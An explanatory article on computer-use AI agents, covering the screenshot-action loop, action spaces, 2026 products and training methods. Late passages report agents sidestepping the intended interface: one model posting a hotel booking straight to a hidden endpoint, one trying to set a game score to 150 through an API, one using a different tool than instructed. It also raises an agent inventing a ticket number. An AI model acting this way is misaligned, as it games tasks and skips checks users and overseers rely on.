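# Computer-use agents: how they act on screens and websites, and how far training predicts what they will do

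## What is a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the program that runs it, that completes tasks by operating software through the same screen interface that people use. The model receives an image of the screen, outputs an action such as a click or a line of typing, and then receives a new image showing the result. Some agents can also run commands. Researchers also call these systems GUI agents, where GUI stands for "graphical user interface", meaning the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, classified 87 agents and 33 datasets from the literature of 2018 to 2024. By late 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and GitHub offered such agents to the public.

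### One task, step by step

Filing an expense claim is a good example task because it is dull, takes several steps and has a result that matters to someone. GitHub (2026) used an expense-report form in the video announcing computer use in Copilot, its programming assistant.

Suppose an employee types, "Claim £42.60 for Tuesday's train to Leeds. The receipt is in my Downloads folder." The model cannot do this alone because it is a neural network that turns text and images into text, and it cannot operate a mouse itself. The harness, the program around the model, supplies screenshots and history, carries out the model's actions and enforces limits.

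The harness first takes a screenshot of the browser, which shows the home page of the claims site. It sends the image to the model along with the employee's instruction and a description of the available actions. The model generates a few sentences of reasoning (there is a "New claim" button at the top right) and then an action in a fixed format, say click(1180, 96), where the numbers are screen coordinates. The harness checks that the action is one it accepts and passes it to the operating system as a mouse click at that point. The site opens an empty form. The harness takes another screenshot, adds it to the history and runs the model again. The next action might be to click the amount field, and the one after that to type "42.60". The loop continues through the date picker, the menu of expense categories and the dialog for attaching the receipt.

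OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the company's first such model, divides the same cycle into perception, reasoning and action. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as complete or requests the user's input. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before it places an order or sends an email, so it would probably also ask before submitting the completed claim form. If the employee agrees, the model outputs a click on "Submit", the site shows a reference number, and the cycle ends.

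A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. An action's effect is what it changes in the software or the world. The last click in the trajectory above is an action, and its effect is a claim in the finance department's queue and possibly £42.60 in a bank account. A click at the same coordinates can have a different effect on another version of the page, such as saving a draft instead of submitting the claim. A final message from the model saying that the claim has gone in doesn't prove that it has. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that checks of success should examine the state of the software rather than the model's own account.

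Zhu and Cai also object to crediting results to the model alone. They treat the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task as a single unit. Their best evidence is SWE-agent, a programming system that gives a language model commands and feedback designed for it. Its designers argued from their results that the choice of interface materially affects the model's behaviour. Likewise, a computer-use agent's score measures how a model performs in a particular harness.

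### The formal version

Researchers describe the loop in notation from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it act and making rewarded behaviour more likely. At each time t, the computer is in a state s_t, which includes every running process and, for a task on the web, the data on the site's server. The agent receives only an observation o_t, usually a screenshot. On the claims site, the screenshot doesn't show the fields further down the page, the login session that will expire in two minutes, or the identical claim that the employee filed yesterday and forgot.

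*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) models computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A transition function gives the probabilities of the possible next states, since the same click may load a page once and time out another time. A reward function takes the finished trajectory and the user's instruction and returns a score between 0 and 1.

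The trained model serves as the policy, written π, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In the simplest version that Sager and colleagues set out, the policy depends only on the instruction and the latest observation, which is not enough for most forms. If the agent attached a receipt on page one, a screenshot of page two may not show it, and an agent without memory might attach it again. Practical agents therefore work from a history h, which contains the instruction and as many of the earlier observations and actions as the harness keeps. π(a | h) is the probability that the next action is a, given the history h, and for any one history these probabilities add up to 1. In an invented example, once the form is complete, a policy might give a probability of 0.90 to clicking "Submit", 0.07 to scrolling up to check the entries and 0.03 to everything else. The system usually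 draws one action at random from this distribution, so two runs can take different actions at an identical screen.

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product over its steps:

P(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …) = P(o₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × P(o₁ | h₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × …

The factors alternate between the agent and the computer. Training the model changes the π factors. The software determines the other factors, and the harness determines the list of actions to which π assigns probabilities.

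The notation leaves out changes that happen on the computer between the agent's actions. Sager and colleagues found that most research does the same, with the harness capturing the screen only after each action. If a notification slides over the "Submit" button just after the screenshot, the agent clicks the notification instead. How much happens out of view also varies by device. *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) argues that researchers should treat web, mobile and desktop agents as distinct regimes, because they differ in what the agent can observe, what its actions mean and what side effects they risk.

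### Chatbots, coding agents and programming interfaces

When the employee asks a chatbot about the train fare, it explains how to file a claim, and the employee files it. Sager and colleagues count only systems that carry out the task themselves as computer-use agents, which excludes those that only produce text for a person to follow.

They also leave out coding agents. A coding agent that uses only a command line works entirely in text when it searches files, edits them and runs tests. Zhu and Cai regard programming as unusually easy to inspect, because version control shows exactly what changed, tests catch some mistakes and a developer can often reverse a bad edit. By contrast, it may be impossible to undo an expense claim once it has been submitted.

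Other assistants act through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which are fixed operations that a service publishes for other programs to call. If the claims site had an API, the whole task might take a single call, such as create_claim(amount=42.60, currency="GBP", date="2026-12-01"), with the receipt attached. The service could check who was calling, reject a claim without a date, log the request and return a claim number.

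Computer-use agents are not sharply separated from other agents. Sager and colleagues count an agent that writes a script to control a browser as a computer-use agent, since the script manipulates the interface directly. Several current products also combine a screen, a command line and API calls in one agent.

Computer-use agents work from screenshots, even though API calls are neater, because nobody has built an API and opened it to outsiders for a great deal of software. GitHub says one purpose of Copilot's new feature is to work with old programs that have a graphical interface but no API or command line. OpenAI made the same case in 2025, calling the screen, mouse and keyboard a "universal interface" that any software designed for people already supports.

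That reach comes with less structure. A click at (640, 812) submits a claim only if the page has finished loading, the window has not scrolled and no dialog box is in the way. If the agent types a date in American order, there may be no check to reject it. Control is also coarser. An employer can let an assistant call create_claim but not approve_claim, whereas a harness that accepts clicks at any coordinates accepts them on both buttons. Zhu and Cai describe the choice as a trade-off between explicit meaning and coverage. They recommend structured calls where these are adequate and the screen as a fallback, with the same rules for both so that the agent can't use the screen to get around them.

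### A short history

Researchers have tried to make programs follow written instructions on a computer since at least 2009, and for years they focused on reinforcement learning. In 2017, Tianlin Shi and colleagues published World of Bits, which introduced a shared set of small web tasks for agents that use a keyboard and mouse. An extended version, MiniWoB++, became a standard test. Its pages are artificial, and Sager and colleagues argue that the pages' uniform code makes agents that read the code instead of looking at the page seem more capable than they are.

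After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, researchers shifted from agents trained specifically for computer use to agents that rely on a language model's general reasoning. Tests also became more realistic. WebArena (2023) provided working copies of several kinds of site, including a shop, a discussion forum and a platform for software projects, and scored agents on the outcome instead of comparing their actions with a reference list. OSWorld (2024) did something similar for whole operating systems, with 369 tasks in real applications on virtual machines that reset between attempts. In the original studies, the best agents completed fewer than 15% of the tasks on each benchmark, while people completed more than 70%.

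Anthropic released the first widely noticed commercial computer-use agent, a public beta for its Claude model, in October 2024. Claude interpreted images of the screen, moved the pointer, clicked buttons and typed on a virtual keyboard (InfoQ, 2025). The education consultant Leon Furze recalls in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that it ran only inside a virtual computer with a few applications. Anthropic warned that the feature was experimental and could misread screens. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with its Computer-Using Agent, a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Pro subscribers in the United States could try it in a browser product called Operator.

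Operator was a separate system with its own job until later in 2025, when OpenAI merged it with Deep Research, a tool for long research questions, to make ChatGPT agent. The Decoder reported that the new agent had a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for commands and direct API access, and VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that the model chooses among them as it works. By the autumn of 2026, general models were doing this work. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest agents run on GPT-6 Astra, a model the company already had.

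Opinions differ on how capable computer-use agents have become. Furze judges computer use "for the most part" solved, based on a few simple examples. Sager and colleagues call the agents not yet mature for everyday use, but the literature they cover ends in 2024. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide more telling evidence that agents which now beat the human baseline on OSWorld can still fail a task they have already completed.

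### Products in late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026) presents its current agents, called Dots, as always-on agents with settings for access and for approving actions. OpenAI first offered them only to Pro subscribers, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, adds that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus subscribers in the United States can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT.

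Google added computer use to the Mac version of its Gemini app on 19 November, for paying subscribers in the United States. Gemini works in a background window while the user does something else. Users choose which apps it can access and "approve key actions before they happen", according to Google's product manager, in a company blog post quoted in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026). Deutscher notes that the Mac version of Meta's agent, Muse, can also operate local apps, and that both Muse and Dots can keep working in the cloud when the user's computer is off. GitHub has offered computer use in Copilot as a public preview on Mac and Windows since 1 October. Copilot asks for approval before it takes control of an app, and organisations can switch the feature off.

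### Permission, competence and disposition

When an employee allows an agent to use a browser, that approval settles what the agent may operate and very little else. Three questions about such an agent have separate answers.

The harness and the accounts behind it determine what the interface permits. An approval for a whole browser covers both the claims site and the payroll site in the next tab, however good or bad the model is.

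An agent's competence is what it can do correctly when it tries. In a handful of trials that OpenAI published in 2025, its agent entered a shopping list in a to-do application in ten out of ten attempts, but formatted a short text correctly in an online editor in only four out of ten. The harness allowed every click that the editing task needed. OpenAI attributed the difficulty partly to a type of interface that had rarely appeared in the model's training, and partly to imprecise text editing.

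An agent's disposition is what it tends to do. Suppose the train receipt is missing from the Downloads folder. The agent could ask the employee, submit the claim without a receipt, search the employee's email for a copy, or type a made-up ticket number into the form. The interface may permit all four, and a competent agent could do any of them, so neither the interface nor the agent's competence determines which one it will do.

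OpenAI's safeguards for Operator show why the difference between permission and disposition matters. OpenAI blocked certain websites, including many gambling sites, so Operator did not have permission to open them, whatever the model's output. Asking before placing an order is a disposition, because training made Operator likely to ask but it could still click "Submit" without asking. Instructions can also shift such a habit. In an OSWorld demonstration on the same page, the prompt gives the model full authority to act and includes a request not to seek confirmation.

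Permission determines which actions can appear in π(a | h). Competence and disposition both affect the probabilities of those actions, so they are easy to confuse. If a trajectory ends with the claim filled in but not submitted, the agent may have failed to find the button, or it may have found the button and stopped. Telling the agent plainly to submit can help distinguish the two. If it then submits, it was already able to, but if it still doesn't, it could be unable or unwilling, and the screenshots alone may not show which.

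## How is the set of actions constructed?

Before an agent runs, its designers choose which actions the harness will accept and how the model must write them. This set of actions is called the action space, and the basic ones, such as clicking a point or typing a string, are called primitive actions. Designs differ most in how the model specifies where to act. Suppose the "Submit" button on the expense form has its centre at pixel (640, 200), on a screen 1280 pixels wide and 800 high. Depending on the design, the model picks the button from a numbered list, gives its coordinates, or writes a line of code that moves the mouse there. Some harnesses also accept shell commands or calls to particular applications, so the agent can do part of the work without using the form.

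### Numbered elements

Early agents mostly chose from a list of on-screen elements, according to *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The harness finds the buttons, links and text fields on the screen, numbers them and sends the list to the model, which answers with an action such as click(14). The harness then looks up the position of element 14 and clicks there, so it does most of the grounding, the work of turning "the Submit button" into a place on the screen.

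On a website, the list of elements can come from the page's code. It can also come from the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser provides for screen readers and other assistive software. According to the benchmark paper *OSWorld* (2024), an entry in the tree can give an element's type, state (such as whether a checkbox is ticked) and position. A program can also draw numbered boxes on the screenshot, a technique called Set-of-Marks, so that the model sees each element with its number.

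In *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark of tasks in Windows, an agent can move the pointer to a numbered element with `move_id(14)` or to a point on the screen with `move_abs(640, 200)`. It can then click with `single_click()`.

An agent that chooses from a list avoids clicking a few pixels off target, but it can't click anything the list leaves out. *OSWorld* warns that page code is often long and noisy, and sometimes unavailable, and that developers may not have described an application's controls clearly. An icon may appear in the accessibility tree as a button with no name, and a drawing canvas may appear as a single element, however many shapes it contains.

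### Screen coordinates

When the model gives coordinates instead, it works from the screenshot and writes a command such as click(640, 200). It can then act on anything visible, labelled or not, but it has to do the grounding itself. This was a serious weakness in 2024. *OSWorld* examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents and found that more than 75% contained inaccurate clicks, even though the model had often planned the steps correctly.

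Many models don't write pixel positions at all. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleCUA*, trained an agent that gives every position on a grid of 1000 × 1000, whatever the size of the screen. Its system prompt even states that the screen's resolution is 1000 × 1000. The harness converts a grid position (g, k) to pixels on a screen W pixels wide and H high:

x = g × W / 1000  and  y = k × H / 1000

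On a 1280 × 800 screen, (500, 250) becomes x = 500 × 1.28 = 640 and y = 250 × 0.8 = 200, the centre of the "Submit" button. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, the same pair becomes (1920, 540), which is still halfway across and a quarter of the way down.

The grid reduces precision somewhat. At 1280 × 800, neighbouring grid points are 1.28 pixels apart horizontally and 0.8 vertically, so rounding can't explain a missed button. At 3840 × 2160, the spacing is 3.84 pixels by 2.16, and a button 48 pixels wide still spans at least twelve grid columns. But the border that a user drags to widen a spreadsheet column may respond only within a strip three pixels wide. About 22% of the possible positions for such a strip fall entirely between two grid columns, where the model can't write a click that hits the border.

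Operating systems usually enlarge everything on screens this dense, which makes the strip wider in pixels and removes much of the difficulty. The difficulty remains when the target itself is tiny, such as a single point on a curve in a design program, and an agent may have to zoom in first.

Converting between coordinate systems causes larger errors. On a high-density Mac display, a screenshot can have two pixels for every unit that the operating system uses to place the mouse. A button at (1280, 400) in the screenshot is then at (640, 200) for the mouse, so the harness must halve the coordinates or it will click in the wrong place. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which presents a set of tools for desktop agents, describes such mix-ups as a common failure. The model can also misjudge positions when the display changes. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's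 clicks could drift off their targets after the resolution changed.

### Code or a fixed list

OSWorld gives agents two ways to write the same mouse and keyboard actions. It mainly uses the one in which the model writes Python code with pyautogui, an open-source library that controls the mouse and keyboard. The click on "Submit" is pyautogui.click(x=640, y=200), and saving a file is pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 's'). Anything that follows the library's syntax counts as an action, as do the special words WAIT, DONE and, for a task the agent judges impossible, FAIL.

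The alternative, computer_13, is a fixed list of 13 action types, plus the same three special ones. Each type has named parameters, so the click becomes CLICK with x = 640 and y = 200. The designers made this version for reinforcement learning, because a finite set of distinct actions gives the training process less to search through. They preferred pyautogui for their own tests because it takes fewer words to describe in the prompt.

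If any syntactically valid pyautogui code counts as an action, an agent can use every function in the library, not just those on a fixed list. *OSWorld* reports that models sometimes wrote pyautogui.locateOnScreen('Apple.png'), which searches the screen for a match to a picture file. This code is valid and might help an agent that can't otherwise find an icon, but it works only if the picture file exists.

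Code can also pack several primitives into one action. To select a range of items, a person clicks the first, holds Shift, clicks the last and releases Shift. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) shows a recorded attempt that used four separate actions for this, and its own version that uses one block of code. The block is faster, but the model sees no screenshot until all four operations have run. If the first click opens an unexpected dialog, the other three operations still run. Step counts are also hard to compare between designs, since an agent that can do four things per step can do more within a 50-step limit.

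### ScaleCUA's actions in full

ScaleCUA has 16 primitive actions for OSWorld tasks. Nine are for the mouse, and each takes a position. Five of these are clicks: left_click, right_click, middle_click, double_click and triple_click. The other four are mouse_move, left_click_drag, which drags in a single action, and left_mouse_down and left_mouse_up, which press and release the left button separately. Three actions are for the keyboard: key presses a key or a combination such as ctrl+s, hold_key holds a key down for a set time, and type enters a string. The scroll action takes a direction and an amount. Of the remaining three, screenshot captures the screen, wait pauses, and cursor_position reports where the pointer is.

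Lv and colleagues added three actions for a second benchmark, ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. The action `done` signals that a task is complete, `answer` submits a computed value, and `write_file` saves text to a file without opening a terminal.

*Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the actions available to two other agents, UI-TARS-1.5 from ByteDance and EvoCUA from Meituan, both Chinese companies.

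| | ScaleCUA (OSWorld) | UI-TARS-1.5 | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | left_click, right_click, middle_click, double_click, triple_click | click, left_double, right_single | left_click, right_click, middle_click, double_click, triple_click |
| Moving and dragging | mouse_move, left_click_drag, left_mouse_down, left_mouse_up | drag | mouse_move, left_click_drag |
| Keyboard | key, hold_key, type | hotkey, type | key, key_down, key_up, type |
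| Scrolling | scroll (four directions) | scroll (up or down) | scroll, hscroll |
| Waiting and checking | wait, screenshot, cursor_position | wait | wait |
| Ending the task | none listed | finished | terminate (success or failure) |
| Number of primitives | 16 | 9 | 15 |

The action lists overlap heavily, but small differences determine whether an agent can do certain things at all. The agent in *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng et al., 2026) has separate key_down and key_up actions so that it can hold Shift while selecting several items. UI-TARS-1.5 has no such pair, so it can press a shortcut but can't hold a key down while it clicks. It would need another way to select five files scattered through a folder.

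ScaleCUA's list instead has separate actions for pressing and releasing the mouse button. The agent can hold the button down while moving through a series of points, which lets it trace a curve, for example around a person in a photograph. With the other two lists, an agent can only drag from one point to another, and if it chains short drags together, the button is released after each one.

Action sets also differ in whether they let an agent report failure. This matters in OSWorld, where 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible and an agent should recognise this and say so. EvoCUA can end a task with `terminate` and the status "failure", but UI-TARS-1.5 can only end one with `finished`, which marks it as complete.

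### From primitives to effects

An entry such as left_click becomes a full action only when the model supplies a position. On ScaleCUA's grid, each coordinate has 1000 possible values, so left_click covers 1000 × 1000, or one million, possible clicks on a screen. The four other kinds of click bring the total to five million. Dragging from any grid point to any other adds about a trillion possible actions, and the number of strings an agent can type has no practical limit.

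Many of these actions are duplicates as far as the software is concerned. If the "Submit" button is 100 pixels wide and 30 high, it covers about 2,900 points of the grid at 1280 × 800, and a left click on any of them submits the claim. To find the probability that an agent submits the claim at its next step, one has to add up the policy's probabilities for all of those clicks, and for pressing Enter if the form accepts that as well:

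P(submit | h) = sum of π(a | h) over every action a that submits the form

The list of primitives doesn't show which actions belong in that sum, because the effect of a click or keyboard shortcut depends on the software. Ctrl+D, for example, bookmarks a page in Chrome but closes the session at an empty prompt in many terminals. Even typing depends on the machine. Xue and colleagues had to correct the keyboard settings of their virtual machines because a clash could turn < into >.

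For the same reason, an agent with a short list of primitives can do many tasks that aren't on the list. ScaleCUA's list has no action for installing software, but Lv and colleagues show the agent installing a new desktop theme in 47 steps. It found the theme on a website, downloaded it, and then extracted and applied it with commands in a terminal window. The system prompt had given it the administrator's password. An agent that can click and type can use any program it can open, unless something outside the action space stops it.

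### What older data left out

Zhang and colleagues trace how the numbered list also shaped the training data of later agents, most of which no longer use one. A list of elements turns every action into a choice of one button, link or field to click. When researchers moved to models that output coordinates, they still collected training examples from web pages and accessibility trees. These sources give the position of each standard control, so a program can produce tens of millions of examples of the form "for this description, click inside this box". They don't record the path someone's mouse takes when tracing the edge of an object in a photograph.

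A typical grounding test also uses a single point. It gives the model a screenshot and an instruction, then checks whether the point the model returns is inside the right control. ScreenSpot-Pro made this harder by using professional software with very small targets, but each answer is still one click. A drag has two ends to check, and sometimes their order matters. A person can select a sentence by dragging in either direction, but a drag that draws a circle outward from its centre has to start there.

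As a result, training and testing left out much ordinary office work. Zhang and colleagues divide the objects that people act on into standard controls, text, tables, canvases and natural images, and the actions into clicks, drags and drawing with many points. By their count, earlier grounding tests covered at most three types of task, all clicks, while their own test, CUActSpot, covers twelve types.

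This neglect seems to matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 200 tasks with GPT-5.4 on a Windows machine and examined the failures, leaving out those caused by system faults. In the work tasks, the leading source of error was putting an action in the wrong place, and complex interactions failed far more often than simple clicks. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the tasks themselves. Still, all three lists in the table above include a drag action, so an agent that can't resize a column usually has the action it needs but uses it badly.

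### Shell commands and application calls

Some designers avoid the difficulty by giving the agent other ways to act. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines mouse and keyboard actions with calls to functions inside applications. For example, in an invented notation, set_cell("A1", "Month") would write a heading into a spreadsheet without any clicking. This is an API in the sense used earlier, except that the agent's developers write it.

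The designers automated most of the work of writing the agent's functions. A user supplies examples of tasks in an application, and a language model identifies which functions the tasks need and which don't exist yet. It then writes the missing functions using the application's Python libraries, along with tests that check whether each function runs and returns the right result. When a function fails, the model receives the error message and tries again until the tests pass. The designers kept the functions general because a separate function for every task would give the agent too many to choose from.

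With GPT-4o, the screen-only version completed 11.2% of OSWorld tasks and the combined version completed 26.2%. The largest gains were in professional software, from 14.3% to 41.6%, and in office software, from 6.2% to 27.9%, where one call can replace a long series of clicks in a document. In workflows that span several applications, success rose only from 7.5% to 10.8%. GPT-4o was also worse at clicking than newer models are, so part of the gain may come from having it click less.

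Chen and colleagues chose the shell instead because it comes with the operating system, so nobody has to build functions for each program. In HybridCUA, every action except waiting, answering and ending the task has the form bash(command, timeout). To copy the train receipt, the agent could write bash("cp ~/Downloads/receipt.pdf ~/claims/", 10). To click "Submit", it puts a short piece of pyautogui code inside the same kind of bash call.

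Giving a model access to the shell without training it to use one made it worse. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 38.8% of OSWorld tasks with screen actions alone and 18.4% when it could also use the shell. It also took fewer steps with the shell, which the researchers attribute to failing early. They then trained two versions of the model on comparable demonstrations and identical reinforcement-learning tasks. The hybrid version, which could use both the screen and the shell, completed 53.6% of tasks and averaged 14.0 steps per task, while the screen-only version completed 50.4% and averaged 22.1. This is better evidence about the interface than the GPT-4o comparison, since both versions had training suited to their actions. It suggests that a shell reduces the number of steps more than it raises the success rate.

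The trained agent used the shell for 64% of its steps overall and 84% in operating-system tasks, but in Chrome 74% of its steps were screen actions. It checked results almost entirely through the shell (98.4% of those steps) and used the screen more often when it had to position something by eye.

The format of the actions affected performance even when it didn't change what the agent could do. Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on the same demonstrations in two formats, one with separate tools for the screen and the shell and the other with the single bash action. After this stage of training, the model scored 38.8% with the separate tools and 46.0% with the single action.

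### Screen-only or hybrid?

The best argument for limiting an agent to the screen is that it can perform very well without a separate channel for commands, particularly if it can open a terminal with the mouse. ScaleCUA, which observes the computer only through screenshots, reached 68.7% on OSWorld, compared with 53.6% for HybridCUA. Both started from Qwen3.5-9B, but they used different training tasks and harnesses, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a shell.

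Liu and colleagues argue for a middle course that keeps the interface but uses coordinates less. A screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button. The accessibility tree may show this, and may also let the harness press the button directly instead of clicking at a point. Their system, Tactile, therefore tries labelled elements first. If these are missing or unclear, it uses optical character recognition to find visible text and clicks on that. It uses visual control for everything else. After an action that should change something, it checks the screen again for evidence of the change.

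On a set of Mac tasks, adding Tactile raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about ten points where applications described their controls well and under six where they didn't, which is consistent with the idea that the labels caused the improvement. Results for three other agents also improved, but these are harder to interpret. For each task, Liu and colleagues took the best result from three settings, one without Tactile and two with it, and compared that with the result without it. An agent whose results vary would benefit from the extra attempts even if Tactile had no effect, and the researchers call the figure an upper bound.

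Labels are also missing in the same places as in the older data. In the video editor CapCut, Tactile could find menus and text fields in the accessibility tree, but the timeline and the handles for trimming a clip still needed visual control. Lists of elements can also become unwieldy. When the agent opened the date picker to schedule a meeting in Zoom, the application exposed 468 elements. Tactile shortens such lists before passing them to the model, but this may remove an element that the task needs later.

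Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about hybrids, which is that agents now mostly avoid the interface they are supposed to use. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it is developing a separate model for fast mouse control, but it gives specific examples from OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's code, found the internal address that accepts bookings and sent the reservation there. When asked to combine two images in the editor GIMP, it wrote a Python script. An agent in the original OSWorld tests had already done something similar, cutting a video with the command-line program ffmpeg although it was told to use GIMP.

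Steelman Labs believes that agents use scripts because they are poor at clicking, and that using the interface directly would be cheaper and more reliable. HybridCUA's results count against direct use being better as a general rule, since its trained agent finished more tasks in fewer steps with the shell than without it. Poor clicking is a plausible explanation in games and other tasks that need quick reactions, but a model might also choose scripts because it is good at writing them.

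The user mainly needs the shortcut to have the same effect as the interface would. Renaming 200 files with a shell command gives the same result as renaming them in the file manager, but a reservation sent straight to a hotel's server skips whatever the page does first, such as showing the cancellation terms or warning about a duplicate booking. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game and instead tried to set its score to 150 through the site's API. Leaving the shell out of the action space would not have been enough to prevent this, because the agent searched the game's code with the same kind of typing action it would use to fill in a form.

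## How are agents trained to choose actions?

A harness may accept a million different left clicks, most of them useless at any given moment. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the useful clicks more likely. Developers usually do this in stages. They start with a model already trained on general text and images, teach it to find things on a screen, train it to imitate recorded work, and then reward it for succeeding at tasks in running software. Some developers skip a stage or combine several in one run.

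### General pretraining and grounding

General pretraining teaches a model to predict text and to relate text to images, using data largely from the web. It gives an agent most of its knowledge of the world, such as the fact that an expense claim needs a date. It does not require recordings of people using computers.

In 2025 this was not nearly enough to make a working agent. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from Alibaba, completed 5.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, with up to 100 steps per task. When the researchers showed the same model screens from recorded human work and asked only for the next action, its answer was acceptable 67% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Picking one sensible action is far easier than finishing a task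 that needs twenty. Newer general models start from a higher base, perhaps because developers now include computer-use data earlier in training. Lv and colleagues list Qwen3.5-9B at 41.8% on OSWorld before their own training.

Models learn where things are on a screen from grounding data, which matches descriptions to places on a screenshot. Wang and colleagues used existing collections and added 189,000 boxes that a program extracted from accessibility trees. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, from October 2024, calls training Claude to count pixels accurately "critical", because without this skill the model struggled to give mouse commands. However, grounding alone doesn't enable an agent to choose what to click next. A smaller Qwen2.5-VL model found the right place in 87% of cases on one grounding test but completed only 3.9% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified.

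### Imitating recorded work

A recorded demonstration supplies what grounding data lacks, namely the action that a person took at each point in a task. Imitation learning turns every step into a pair, with the history h as the input and the recorded action a as the correct answer. Training then minimises this loss:

L = −Σ log π(a | h)

The loss is a sum over all the recorded steps. If the model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the probability is 0.1, the step adds about 2.3, so the largest corrections come from steps where the model gave the person's action a low probability.

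The model writes an action as a string of tokens (short pieces of text), and training adds up the loss over all the tokens, including any written reasoning. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that training on long reasoning often made models worse at grounding, which means finding the right place on the screen to act. Their dataset averages 210 tokens of reasoning per step, whereas a click might take a dozen, so most of the loss comes from the reasoning. They gave the action tokens more weight and mixed in examples without reasoning.

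Imitation also copies habits. If the people in the recordings always click "Submit" without asking anyone, the agent learns from the same examples both to find the button and to click it without asking. The training loss has no separate terms for skills and habits.

### OpenCUA: recorded human work

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that runs in the background on annotators' own computers and records the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. They gave the annotators a list of about 200 applications and websites, asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, and rejected any with fewer than five. The resulting public dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The tasks average 18.6 steps.

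A raw recording can contain thousands of tiny events, so a set of rules condenses it. Successive key presses become one typed string, and a mouse movement is reduced to its start and end. The program then pairs each action with a screenshot, using the last visibly different frame from before the mouse began to move. A frame from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the button, and a model could learn simply to click wherever the pointer is. *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents*, a patent filing based on 2024 applications by the company Adept, describes another solution, in which an intermediary program intercepts the user's action, saves the state of the interface before anything changes, and translates the action into a command that reproduces it.

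When the researchers trained a model directly on about 27,000 recordings, it completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. They concluded that the training data needed reasoning to connect each screen to the recorded action, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write it. One prompt had Claude compare the screens before and after each step and look for mistakes. Another had it write a train of thought leading to the recorded action, and a third had it clarify vague task descriptions. The reasoning is a reconstruction, since Claude could see the recorded action when writing it and nobody recorded what the annotators were thinking. With about the same number of recordings, the full training method reached 18.5%. It also included more screenshots from earlier steps and a lot of general training data, so the gain can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

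The recipe also makes use of annotators' errors, whereas earlier projects required flawless demonstrations. If someone opens the wrong menu and then closes it, the loss skips the first step, but that step stays in the history the model sees when it is trained on the second. The model can therefore learn to correct the mistake without being trained to make it.

The largest OpenCUA model completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified. Its training data included 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 model produced with the help of a grounding model, so the score does not measure the effect of human demonstrations alone.

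### How small errors compound

Demonstrations mostly show the screens that competent people reach, so an agent that makes a mistake may end up on a screen unlike any in its demonstrations. Suppose a trained agent errs with probability at most ε on any screen like the ones in its demonstrations. If mistakes had no effect on later screens, the agent would make at most εT mistakes on average in a task with T steps.

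Now suppose that a mistake leads to screens that the demonstrations never showed, and that the agent then gets everything wrong until the end. A first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1, because it spoils that step and all the later ones. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. Adding up the possibilities gives

expected cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

If an agent trained to imitate demonstrations has at most a probability ε of making its first mistake at any given step, and gets every later step wrong after that, the expected number of wrong steps in a T-step task is at most εT(T+1)/2, which is never more than εT². With ε = 0.01, the bound for a 20-step task is 2.1 wrong steps, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. For a 40-step task it is 8.2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound. In *Efficient Reductions for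 Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that imitation learning has a similar quadratic bound on its regret, which measures how much worse the learner does than the demonstrator.

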